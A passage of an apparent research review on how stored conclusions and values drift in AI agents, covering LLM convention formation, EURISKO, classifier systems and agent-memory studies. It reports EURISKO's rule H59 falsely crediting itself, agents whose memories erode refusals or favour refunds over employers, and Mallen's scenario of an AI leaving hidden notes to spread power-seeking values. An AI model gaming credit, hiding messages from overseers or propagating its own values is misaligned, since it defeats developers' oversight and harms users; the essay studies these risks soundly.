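Tanaka tested these predictions on groups of 2 to 32 agents, all running either GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents repeatedly named the same object, choosing from three meaningless labels such as "hdsad". Each agent remembered the last ten labels it had heard, and the order of the options changed every time. The agents received no reward for agreeing. Tanaka ran each group size five times with each model.

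Both models followed the predicted pattern closely. Early growth in agreement fell roughly as $1/N^2$, and the number of interactions before consensus rose roughly as $N^2$. A single value of $a$ for each model fitted groups of all sizes. In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents and ten labels, agents sent $m$ labels at a time, up to four, and the rate of early drift fell roughly as $1/m$. To test the change from luck to bias, Tanaka gave GPT-4o agents the labels "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied between runs with eight agents, but with 800 it was consistently "Cat".

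The experiments support the formula's general shape better than its exact numbers. Tanaka chose $a$ to fit the results rather than measuring it separately. Five runs is also few for a random process. The consensus times leave out runs that had not settled by the end, which could make large groups seem to reach consensus faster than they do.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a similar effect of group size in a game that rewarded agents for choosing the same word. For one pair of words, one of the two won 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of GPT-4o runs as the groups grew. They simulated these groups using the model's probability of choosing each word after different experiences. The group size at which the winner became certain ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

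But Flint and colleagues also found biases that Tanaka's formula does not cover. Some groups reliably settled on one word although their members had started out neutral, and others settled on the word their members had initially liked less. When agents chose between "her" and "his", groups converged on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with two others, although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. The bias depended on how the agents reacted to what they had heard, so testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed it.

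Evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and used it to help one another with the test. They assembled their usernames from pieces such as "Scout" and "Helper". *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) compares 1,201 of these names with a model in which newcomers copy pieces at random from the last thirty names and invent a new piece 7% of the time. The model produced 252 distinct pieces, while the agents used 256. The most common piece appeared in 477 names in the model and 432 on the wiki.

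The agents may have had preferences despite this good fit. The two most common pieces were "Open" and "AI", which are hardly arbitrary choices for agents from OpenAI. De Marzo and colleagues found clearer signs of preference in how the agents wrote. The agents mostly copied the style of the page they were editing, but an agent that saw only "confirmed" in lower case still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. Habits like this keep bringing back forms that copying alone might have eliminated.

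### Drift in what nobody selects

Ideas can also change without competing, if small errors accumulate as a machine copies them repeatedly. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied this in very small language models that reproduce by writing a text that is also a program. Running the program trains a new model, which learns to write the same text, occasionally with mistakes. Hintze followed three lines of descent, each with different extra content in its text.

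One line carried instructions for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. At each step, Hintze selected offspring for their score in the game. The starting instructions handled 47.5% of the blocks correctly, and those produced after 107 steps handled all of them. Another line carried 100 facts, which played no part in selection. After 300 steps, 26 of these had changed. One, presumably a question about a sport originally, had become "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" The model still answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

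The third line carried a short story that no part of the program used. The story lost its title, and its meaning moved steadily away from the original. It also shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, but this may not have been chance alone, because selection in this line favoured copying that used fewer resources, and shorter texts take fewer resources to copy.

Even the copying mechanism deteriorated where selection did not act on it. In the line selected for the game, a mutation doubled the computation needed for each copy, and it persisted because selection did not depend on how much computation was used. Similarly, if the water agent judged its notes only by whether the taps ran, its notes on cost could become less and less reliable. Hintze's results come from single lines of very small models, though, and these models reproduce by a method that makes errors far more likely than ordinary file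 copying does.

### From many agents to one

Tanaka's labels had no right answer, and the agents were separate copies of a model. Applying the formula to processes inside one AI is an inference, and it isn't obvious what $N$ would be. It could be the number of copies running at once or the number of parts that exchange results. A file of notes is closer to Riis's text, because each note occupies a place and has no beliefs of its own.

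The inference is most plausible for an AI whose parts communicate in short written messages. Suppose the water agent's forecaster gives a dry summer a 55% chance, but writes only "expect a dry summer". The planner may prepare for one as if it were certain, and the forecaster may later read the plan as further evidence of drought. If the forecaster writes "55%" instead, the planner can use the full estimate. Reporting a probability takes hardly more effort than reporting a guess, so a bounded agent could prevent much of this drift without rechecking anything. This would be harder for a complicated plan, because the agent may not be able to list all the alternatives, let alone estimate their probabilities.

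### What evidence changes

Agents that learn only from one another gain no information about the world, and random copying can destroy the information they already have. Suppose 101 agents answer a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. If the agents instead copied one another at random until they all agreed, the final answer would be right only 60% of the time.

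Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved a related result about debate between language models: if each agent treats the other agents' answers as evidence, its expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. They also tested five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven sets of questions. A vote before debate was right 76.9% of the time on average. When the agents first debated for two to five rounds, seeing all of one another's answers, the vote was right 70.5% to 73.8% of the time.

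The result changed when Choi and colleagues gave correct answers an advantage by having any agent that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. On a set of logic questions, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, so it shows only how much a perfect check of the answers would help.

A weaker check can also help. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the model so that each agent also judges the arguments for itself. If an agent's judgement favours the truth even slightly, its expected belief in the right answer rises every round. The rise shrinks each time because new evidence counts for less as old evidence accumulates. The agents' answers also become more alike, which makes voting less useful. If the answers of 100 agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, then by the paper's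 formula a vote among them is about as informative as a vote among nine independent agents.

We can represent evidence in Tanaka's formula as another bias. Suppose evidence gives the true label a bias of 0.03, and a false label has a bias of 0.01 because it is easier to use. The net bias towards the true label is 0.02, and with 800 agents that label almost always wins. If we swap the two numbers, the false label almost always wins. A larger group therefore makes the true label more likely to win only if evidence influences the agents more than ease of use does. *Cognitive Cells* proposes measuring how much evidence it takes to move groups of small language models from settling on answers by chance to reliably settling on correct ones.

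Learners also need to keep getting new evidence from the world, because without it even perfect reasoning about each message doesn't prevent drift. As *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) explains, Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of learners who follow Bayes's rule, but see only what the previous learner produced, converges to the learners' prior. The prior is what they believed before seeing any data, so the first learner's observations eventually have no effect.

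Agents with access to evidence may still follow one another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked agents running 13 models to recommend songs from a list of 48. Each agent saw all the titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. When agents chose independently, the songs' popularity was stable. When they could see earlier recommendations, different songs became popular in parallel runs of the experiment. For 12 of the 13 models, the first thirty agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among independent agents did. When the list also put popular songs first, this was true for all 13 models.

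This was stronger than neutral copying, because popularity itself attracted agents. Appeal is also a matter of taste, so none of the agents was exactly wrong. The more capable models were less affected, as were most of those that reason before answering, which suggests further progress may reduce the problem. But each agent read only four sets of lyrics, and the recommendation counts influenced which four. Similarly, if the water agent checked only the notes its search returned, it might examine each one carefully and still never reach the note about the pipeline.

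## How credit for success decides which stored rules survive

An agent that learns whether it succeeded still has to work out which of its stored conclusions deserve the credit. In the earlier calculation, feedback on about 30% of uses was enough to stop the less accurate conclusion B, but each answer there came from a single conclusion, and most results have several causes. If the city gets through a drought, the reason may be the reservoir figure, the repair schedule, a rainy week in August, or all three. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Since the 1970s they have built programs in which rules compete for credit, and some rules gained credit without doing anything useful.

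### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 as a program that would discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so heuristics could examine and rewrite one another. Each concept had a worth of up to 1,000, and other things being equal, EURISKO chose rules with a higher worth. One such score measured how useful a concept had been to the program itself, including how compact it was and how little computing time it had wasted, so EURISKO gave some credit for ease of use from the start.

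The program is best known for designing fleets for the war game Traveller. It won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. It learned by simulating battles. For example, the worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as ships that carried them kept losing.

EURISKO also recorded who had created each concept. The journalist George Johnson writes that these records at first contained only Lenat's name, but the names of heuristics appeared more and more often. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what it was doing so well. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth. This was hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually set aside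 a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

H59 is good evidence that an idea can gain standing inside a single program for reasons unrelated to truth or usefulness. Nobody had bred it for this, unlike the contagious ideas in *Mind Viruses*. But H59 increased its own standing, not the number of its copies. It might eventually have had descendants, since another heuristic recommended generalising whatever had often succeeded. We can't tell, because Lenat reviewed the results about every twelve hours of running time and deleted the heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable.

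EURISKO removed another bad rule without human help. It had generalised a successful heuristic, H12, by changing "and" to "or" in the test for whether the heuristic might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was no more often relevant, like the note about stored water that came up in nearly every search. EURISKO detected the mistake, deleted the rule and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented it, two of which it kept in some form. It could do this because the bad rule, unlike H59, had not corrupted the record of what happened after each match.

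The story of H59 rests on Lenat's own account, and for decades hardly anyone else had seen the program run. Others may now be able to check it, because White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, reported finding the code among Lenat's old Stanford files, and another enthusiast has since got it running.

### Rules that pay one another

John Holland introduced classifier systems in the 1970s. A classifier is a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if the north pump overheats, switch to the south pump". Each rule has a strength, and when several rules match a situation, they bid to act. According to Monash University's *Learning Classifiers* (2013), a rule's bid depends on its strength and on how specific its condition is. The winner transfers strength equal to its bid to the rules that acted just before it, and gains strength from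 whichever rule acts next or from a reward from the environment. The system replaces weak rules with altered copies of strong ones.

Suppose a rule bids a tenth of its strength $S$ and earns an income $I$ each time it acts. Its strength afterwards is

$$S' = 0.9\,S + I,$$

which settles at $S = 10I$. At that point the rule pays out exactly what it takes in, so its bid is a fair estimate of what acting is worth. A rule that contributes to a later success can therefore become strong even if it never receives a reward directly.

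If a rule's income varies, its strength reflects the average. This causes problems when a rule does very well in common situations and badly in rare ones. Suppose the water agent decides each week whether to pump from the northern or the southern reservoir. In nine weeks out of ten, the northern reservoir is the right choice and earns a reward of 1,000. In the tenth, algae contaminate the northern reservoir, so the southern one is right, but it earns only 100 because its water is expensive to pump. The wrong choice earns nothing.

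| Rule | Average reward | Average error if the rule predicts its average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always pump from the north | 900 | 180 |
| In ordinary weeks, pump from the north | 1,000 | 0 |
| In algae weeks, pump from the south | 100 | 0 |
| In algae weeks, pump from the north | 0 | 0 |

In an algae week, the wrong rule, "always pump from the north", bids nine times as much as the correct one, "in algae weeks, pump from the south", unless the system gives specific rules a very large advantage. If the two rules also multiply in proportion to their strength, the wrong one can grow from 1% of the pair to 88% in three rounds. Conclusion B, with its 10% advantage in retrieval, took about 48 rounds to reach half.

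*Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* calls strong overgeneral rules the Achilles' heel of traditional classifier systems. Such a rule applies to too many situations and is stronger than the correct rules in some of them. The paper shows that the problem depends on how the environment rewards choices. In our example, the overgeneral rule wins because it carries the strength it earned in ordinary weeks into algae weeks, where it is wrong. If the right choice earned 1,000 every week, the correct rule for algae weeks would win by 1,000 to 900.

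The agent in the example loses little, earning 900 a week on average out of a possible 910. The loss can be much larger. If half the weeks had algae and pumping from the south earned 400 in those weeks, the overgeneral rule would still win with an average of 500, and the agent would earn that instead of a possible 700. "Stored water is always worth having" could survive in the same way, through successes from the years before the pipeline.

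### Rewarding accurate predictions

In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system in which a rule's chance of reproducing depends on how accurately it predicts its reward, not on how large the reward is. The rule "always pump from the north" does badly by this standard. It predicts 900, but the reward is 1,000 nine times out of ten and zero the tenth time. Its average error is

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 900 = 180.$$

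A widely used version of XCS gives full marks to any rule whose error $\varepsilon$ is below a tolerance $\varepsilon_0$. Above that, the rule's accuracy is

$$\kappa = 0.1\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0}\right)^{-5}.$$

With a tolerance of 10, the overgeneral rule's accuracy is about 0.00000005, while the other three rules in the table score 1.

The last rule in the table, "in algae weeks, pump from the north", never earns a reward, so a system based on strength would delete it. XCS keeps it because it correctly predicts a reward of zero. XCS estimates the reward for each action by combining the predictions of the rules that recommend it, giving more weight to those with a better record. In an algae week, the accurate rule lowers the estimate for the northern reservoir to almost zero, and XCS chooses the southern one for its reward of 100. A store of notes could similarly benefit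 from keeping accurate records of what doesn't work, though they take up space.

Comparisons between the two kinds of system favour XCS. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* reports that XCS appears to adapt and generalise well, and attributes the older systems' problems to overgeneral rules. In *Strength or Accuracy?*, Kovacs also concluded that scoring rules by accuracy has several significant advantages. But XCS has a weakness when rewards vary more in some situations than in others, because a correct rule with variable results looks inaccurate.

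Researchers often tested classifier systems on small problems with yes-or-no inputs, but a high score on these problems is poor evidence that a system is good at finding rules. Kovacs and Kerber showed in *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search* that a system could score well on them using only the random rules it started with. The case for XCS rests more on the reasoning about overgeneral rules, which we can check in examples like the one above.

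### Paying only for contributions

A rule can predict a reward accurately without helping to earn it. In a classifier system, many rules can be active at once, and they usually share the reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, pointed out that a rule can then profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if it makes the whole system perform worse. They named EURISKO as another system in which programs could gain at the expense of the whole.

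The Hayek system consists of small programs, called modules, each with some wealth. In every auction, each module works out what it would do next and how valuable the result would be, then bids that amount or all its wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner and becomes the owner of the situation, so only it can act. It collects any reward, as well as the winning bid in the next auction.

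Suppose one module can turn the present situation into one worth 80, so it bids 80. An idle module that changes nothing would have to bid at least 81 to win, and would then sell the unchanged situation to the useful module for 80. It would lose at least 1, plus a small tax on its computing. Hayek removes any module whose wealth falls below its starting capital, so the idle module wouldn't last. Because each module's payment goes to another module, the group can get richer only through payments from the world.

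Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle that required copying a stack of coloured blocks, moving one block at a time, with a reward only at the end. In the best run, Hayek solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200 blocks. Hundreds of modules took turns, each making tens of moves. Rival methods managed eight blocks at most. A function in Hayek's programming language that counted the correctly placed blocks helped in this run. Without it, Hayek reached about 50 blocks.

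They also tested Hayek with its rules broken. When modules could gain money that nobody had paid, the system learned to exploit this instead of solving the puzzles. When money leaked out too quickly, the modules became essentially random. In other runs, they changed only how Hayek chose the winner, so that each bidder's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, as in one classifier system, and these runs never got beyond six blocks. This is strong evidence that the method of assigning credit can decide whether useful rules survive, at least in this kind of system.

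Hayek also rewarded discoverers, the practice H59 had exploited in EURISKO. A wealthy module could create an altered copy of itself, but it had to provide the copy's starting capital. It then received about a tenth of the copy's profits, so it could only take credit for a discovery it had paid for. It also couldn't rewrite the accounts, because its instructions only let it look at blocks, move them, do calculations and declare the puzzle finished. EURISKO's protected code had served the same purpose.

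*Economy of Minds* (2026) applies Hayek's design to language-model agents. They all run the same model, but each has its own prompt, bid and wealth.

### Sub-goals whose results come late

The water agent may not learn for decades whether a reservoir was worth building. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, studied how to assign credit when a long sequence of rules acts before any reward arrives. In Holland's scheme, a rule passes some of its strength, called its bid, only to the rules that acted just before it, so credit for a reward moves back one step each time the sequence runs. If each rule bids a tenth of its strength, the first of $L$ rules takes about $10L$ runs to reach half its final bid. A five-year plan with 60 monthly steps would need about 600 runs, which would take 3,000 years if the agent carried out one plan at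 a time.

Crediting every rule in the sequence as soon as the reward arrives would be faster, but it would also credit any useless rule that happened to take part.

Delay also helps overgeneral rules. Many learning systems value a reward less the further away it is. At a reduction of 10% per step, a reward of 1,000 is worth 387 nine steps earlier and 135 nineteen steps earlier. A rule that often acts just before a success can therefore outbid an accurate rule that prepares for one. Kovacs found in *Strength or Accuracy?* that every non-trivial task with several steps has uneven values of this kind, so strong overgeneral rules are a danger even if every success earns the same reward.

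Hayek coped with late rewards because a module that left the blocks in a good position received its payment in the next auction. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes how the price in an earlier version of Hayek came to estimate future reward. An agent could score its long-range sub-goals similarly. For example, each year it could compare its estimate of a full reservoir's value with the previous year's estimate, and lower the standing of whatever conclusions had led it to expect too much.

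But prices like these are reliable only if someone eventually finds out what the thing is worth. Hayek began with one-block puzzles and moved on to larger ones as it succeeded. If a puzzle ended without a reward, the last owner lost what it had paid, so overpricing didn't last. The city's fifty years will happen only once, and until they are over, every estimate of the reservoir's value may rest on the next one. All of them could be too high, as house prices can be for years. Hayek also did less well when it had few signs of progress to learn from. On Rubik's Cube, it stopped improving after a few days, even in runs that rewarded partial solutions, because further progress required ever longer sequences of moves that showed no benefit until complete.

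Some conclusions, such as "stored water is always worth having", can't be scored for accuracy because they predict nothing definite. The agent could require every sub-goal to come with a prediction it can check soon, such as "the city will need the northern reservoir on at least thirty days this year". That prediction would probably have failed within about a year of the pipeline's opening, which would have been much better than using a stale figure for eleven years.

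The choice of prediction matters, though. The prediction "The northern reservoir will be full on Friday" would nearly always come true, because the agent keeps the reservoir full. To find out whether keeping it full helps provide safe water, the agent would have to know what would have happened if it had spent the money on pipes instead. It could get some evidence by trying different policies in different districts, but not for a decision that affects the whole city at once.

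Simulation is another way to get results sooner. EURISKO spent 1,300 computing hours on its fleets, and each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. But its best ideas mostly exploited loopholes in the rules of the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100 and did no harm. This was what Lenat needed to win the tournament, but it would be useless in a real navy. The water agent could likewise simulate its fifty years thousands of times, but if the simulator left out the pipeline, a full northern reservoir would earn credit every time.

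## Language-model agents that store and reuse their own conclusions

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that gives it tasks, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and returns the results. EURISKO and Hayek stored their rules as code, but these agents store many of their conclusions as ordinary sentences, as the water agent does, so researchers can read the notes and measure their effects. Most experiments on these agents show that a wrong note can lead to a wrong action, and several show errors accumulating. Few show selection, in which some notes displace others because the agent reuses them more.

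### How an agent remembers

A language model by itself carries nothing from one session to the next, because its parameters normally stay fixed after training and it works only from the text currently in front of it (its context). *From Storage to Experience* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason engineers added memory. Agents often choose steps that make sense locally and lose track of the overall goal. A stored statement of the goal can bring them back to it, so memory can reduce drift as well as cause it.

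After each task, the agent or the program that runs it writes a record. This may be a full log of what the agent did and whether it succeeded, or a lesson drawn from the log, such as "look in the fridge before the cupboards". When a new task arrives, a search program typically converts the task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this list with the one for each stored record, and copies the few closest records into the model's context alongside the task.

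Some systems never delete records. Others remove those that the agent rarely retrieves or that have often preceded failures, and some summarise old records. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), repeated summarising is a main reason why stored knowledge becomes less accurate. An agent can also store a clumsy workaround for a simple operation, keep using it, and so never find a better method.

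Developers can instead use online training, which adjusts the model's parameters every few days to take in recent work. The agent then remembers without looking anything up, but its developers can't easily read or delete individual memories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post about agents that keep learning after release, considers the risks much more severe if nobody can read the changes and nothing limits how far they can take the agent from the version its developers tested.

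### Why agents store conclusions

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compared an agent without memory to a person who can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn the job's common errors and exceptions. Herd expected developers to give agents memory so that they could learn these things, and because reasoning costs money. Once an agent has worked out something important, its users don't want to pay for the same reasoning again or risk the agent failing to repeat it.

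The earlier formula for how often to re-derive a conclusion left out that risk because it assumed that derivation always succeeds. Suppose an agent gets a problem right 60% of the time. If it starts afresh at every use, it will be right in 60% of uses. If it stores its first answer and reuses it, there is a 60% chance that it will always be right and a 40% chance that it will always be wrong, so its average accuracy is still 60%. But if the agent can tell when it has succeeded, it can keep trying until it does, store that answer, and be right from then on. The improvement in accuracy from memory therefore depends on how well the agent judges what it stores.

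Herd also argued that a new belief can effectively change an agent's goals. Suppose an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and stores that conclusion. The wording of its values stays the same, but the agent will now apply them very differently. This would be memetic drift if the conclusion came to govern the agent's decisions because it was easy to retrieve. It is not necessarily drift, since the agent may have reached the conclusion by good reasoning.

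In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Herd thought the memory systems were ready but agents were not yet competent enough to use them this way.

### Repeating stored experience

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how an agent's performance depends on what it stores. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, three jobs: writing code to answer clinicians' questions about medical records, predicting a car's path, and identifying attacks on internet-connected devices. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks. The table gives the agents' success rates under four policies for adding their own work to memory.

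| What the agent adds to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Whatever a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only work that matches the known answer well enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's answer tended to resemble the stored answer. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they also found it in the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. As the store grows, close matches become more common and the agent imitates its past answers more closely. If a past answer was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and store it again.

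To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers reran each driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored answers with correct ones. When the agent stored everything, or everything a language model approved, it fell steadily further behind its corrected version. Under the strict policy, the agent started behind but had overtaken the corrected version after about 2,000 tasks. Errors therefore accumulated under some policies but not under another, even with the same model and tasks.

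Xiong and colleagues also tested something close to reuse-based selection by deleting records that the agent had rarely retrieved. The stores shrank by 60% to 85%, but success rates changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The deletions did almost no harm, probably because the search retrieved records that resembled the task, and resemblance is a fair sign of usefulness. The result might have been different if short or vague records had matched every task.

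Deleting records based on how well the agent had done when using them produced larger changes. Success rose by about one to four points with the strict check, but accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when the language model was the judge. As in the classifier systems, selecting records by their results helps only if the agent assigns credit properly.

### Lessons that return after deletion

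Deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects. Suppose the water agent deletes "stored water is always worth having" but keeps its logs from twenty years of filling reservoirs. If it later searches the logs for lessons, it may well write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

One study compared several kinds of memory in text-based simulations of household chores, online shopping and simple science experiments. Three language models went through ten rounds of practice and then attempted tasks they had not practised. On average, agents that stored only logs succeeded in 53.5% of the new tasks, agents that stored only lessons in 49.0%, and agents that stored both in 49.3%. The best design, which succeeded in 59.9%, stored logs, wrote fresh guidance from them when this seemed worthwhile, and discarded the guidance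 after each task.

This design also called the language model least often, about 9.3 times per task compared with 10.2 for the agents that stored only lessons. Calls vary in length, so the design may not have used the least computation. Still, the result weakens the argument's inference that agents with limited computing power need to store conclusions, because such an agent can store what happened and draw conclusions from it when needed.

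In another comparison, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of guidance but either kept it for later tasks or discarded it. For Llama-4-Scout, keeping it lowered success on chores from 54.7% to 26.7% and on shopping from 46.3% to 34.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, which did better overall, success fell by only 3.3 and 6.7 points. Keeping the guidance evidently harmed the more capable model's performance less, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

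It is less certain that errors passed from older lessons to newer ones. For each new lesson, Wang and colleagues traced which older lessons the agent had seen while producing the logs behind it. They counted a lesson as bad if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a bad ancestor were more often bad themselves, in one case by 55 percentage points. But a lesson and its descendants may both have looked bad because the agent retrieved them for similar hard tasks.

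In a separate test on 30 tasks, the agent received lessons written for it. Correct lessons raised its success rate from 23% to 40%, while wrong ones lowered it only to 20%, or about one fewer task completed. A wrong lesson can apparently do little immediate harm if the agent notices that it doesn't work.

Wang and colleagues also tested AutoRefine, a method that makes lessons compete. Their version removes the worst-performing fifth of established lessons every second round. It did better than ordinary lesson storage in one of six settings, equally well in one and worse in four. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so the deletions may not have caused the worse results. But it credits a lesson whenever the agent succeeds with that lesson in its context, whether or not the lesson helped. Baum and Durdanovic had warned about giving credit this way 25 years earlier.

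### When memory worsens an agent's conduct

The experiments so far concern success at tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked whether memory also changes what an agent is willing to do. They had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spend three rounds repairing software and storing the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the stored strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and it produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

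The agent had been learning to fix bugs, so the drop in refusals was an unwelcome side effect of its accumulated notes. There was no sign that particular notes had displaced others. The researchers suspected that the agent relied too heavily on its past experience, so they told it that the memories were only for reference and that it must decide independently. Refusals rose to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

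The researchers also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history contained past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one case, reassurance had worked well with earlier patients, and the agent suggested deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. Across seven models, 71.8% of the responses followed the pattern in the history at the expense of the user or the employer. Without the histories, none did. Telling the agents to treat the histories as references reduced the figure to 51.4%.

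The case closest to selection is a simulated customer-service agent that built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its conduct was stable until about round 60, then worsened sharply. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The sub-goal of pleasing customers had begun to override the company's interests. But the rule gained influence because the agent's measure of success rewarded it, not because it was short or easy to find. This was a single case, and the researchers tested the agent's conduct with ten requests at a time.

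### Sub-goals that outlast their purpose

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" to describe a temporary sub-goal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, an agent that verifies answers may reject good ones because it is trying to eliminate all doubt. The water agent has the same problem with keeping its reservoirs full.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told the models to minimise emissions at first, only as a sub-goal, and to switch to maximising profit after a certain threshold. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch. Most then followed the new goal fairly closely, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

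The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini, an older model, run the fund through the emissions phase and ten steps beyond it. A newer model took over with GPT-4o-mini's whole record in its context. When the emissions phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps. Most of the others identified the goal correctly and invested new money in profitable stocks, but kept the environmental stocks they should have sold. Similarly, the water agent might stop building reservoirs after the pipeline opens but go on paying to keep the old ones full.

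Without an inherited record, the newer models hardly drifted when asked to maximise profit for 30 steps while messages urged them to favour the environment, whereas GPT-4o-mini did. Reasoning at the time of the decision also seemed to help. When Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the instructions midway, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version that reasons before answering usually adopted the new one. These results show how a record can outweigh a goal, but the record didn't multiply or compete with others.

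A remembered preference can also spread into decisions where it doesn't belong. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored facts about users, such as that they were impatient or careful with money, and then gave agents professional tasks to which these facts were irrelevant. All eight models chose worse tool settings more often, at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored facts were neutral. The researchers had repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios as a stress test, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. A single stored note is enough to cause the mistake, which resembles applying "stored water is always worth having" to a city that has plenty of water.

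Better retrieval would not solve every such problem. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated fact even though the current version is also in their context. So the water agent could retrieve and read the note about the pipeline and still plan as if the city depended on the northern reservoir.

### Values that lead an agent to pass them on

In all these cases, the agent passes on its errors unintentionally. Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers values that an agent would pass on deliberately. An AI is misaligned if its aims conflict with those of the people responsible for it. If an AI in one session comes to want long-term influence, it has a reason to make later sessions share its values. Values that give an AI such a reason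 are therefore more likely to be passed on, and many of them are dangerous.

Mallen's example is an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory that people can't read, encouraging later sessions to care more about the issue. Over many sessions, the concern could grow into a reason to take power from the developer.

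Even a rare value could matter, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a harmless quirk appears in 10% of sessions and gets into memory by accident in 1% of those, producing one note per thousand sessions. A wish for influence that appears in only one session in a thousand produces just as many notes if the AI always writes it down. In a later session, an AI that reads about the quirk has no reason to repeat it, but one that adopts the wish will write it down again.

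This differs from the selection described earlier, where conclusion B spread because the agent retrieved it more easily. It also has less to do with bounded rationality. Limited computing power explains why an agent has a memory through which values could pass, but an agent with far more computing power could also want to influence its successors.

Mallen called the risk speculative in 2025 because there were no clear examples, but the evidence has since changed somewhat. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) showed that agents they had prompted to hold misaligned values could pass harmful goals to later agents through memory, while agents without such prompts never did. This shows that values can be inherited through memory, but not that misaligned values arise naturally or that influence-seeking values spread more than others.

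Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) describes a case from ordinary use, when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The post treats this as a trait spreading through the internet. It is a real example of spread, but the trait could have spread without Grok wanting later sessions to share it.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites other cases, documented by Adele Lopez, in which chatbot personas persuaded users to post text online that would bring the same persona back in other chats. In the known cases where language models tried to influence other models' training data, they were playing characters that valued their own survival or replication. This fits Mallen's argument, but we would expect to find such characters among models that try to replicate themselves,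 so these cases provide little evidence about how often influence-seeking values prevail over harmless ones.

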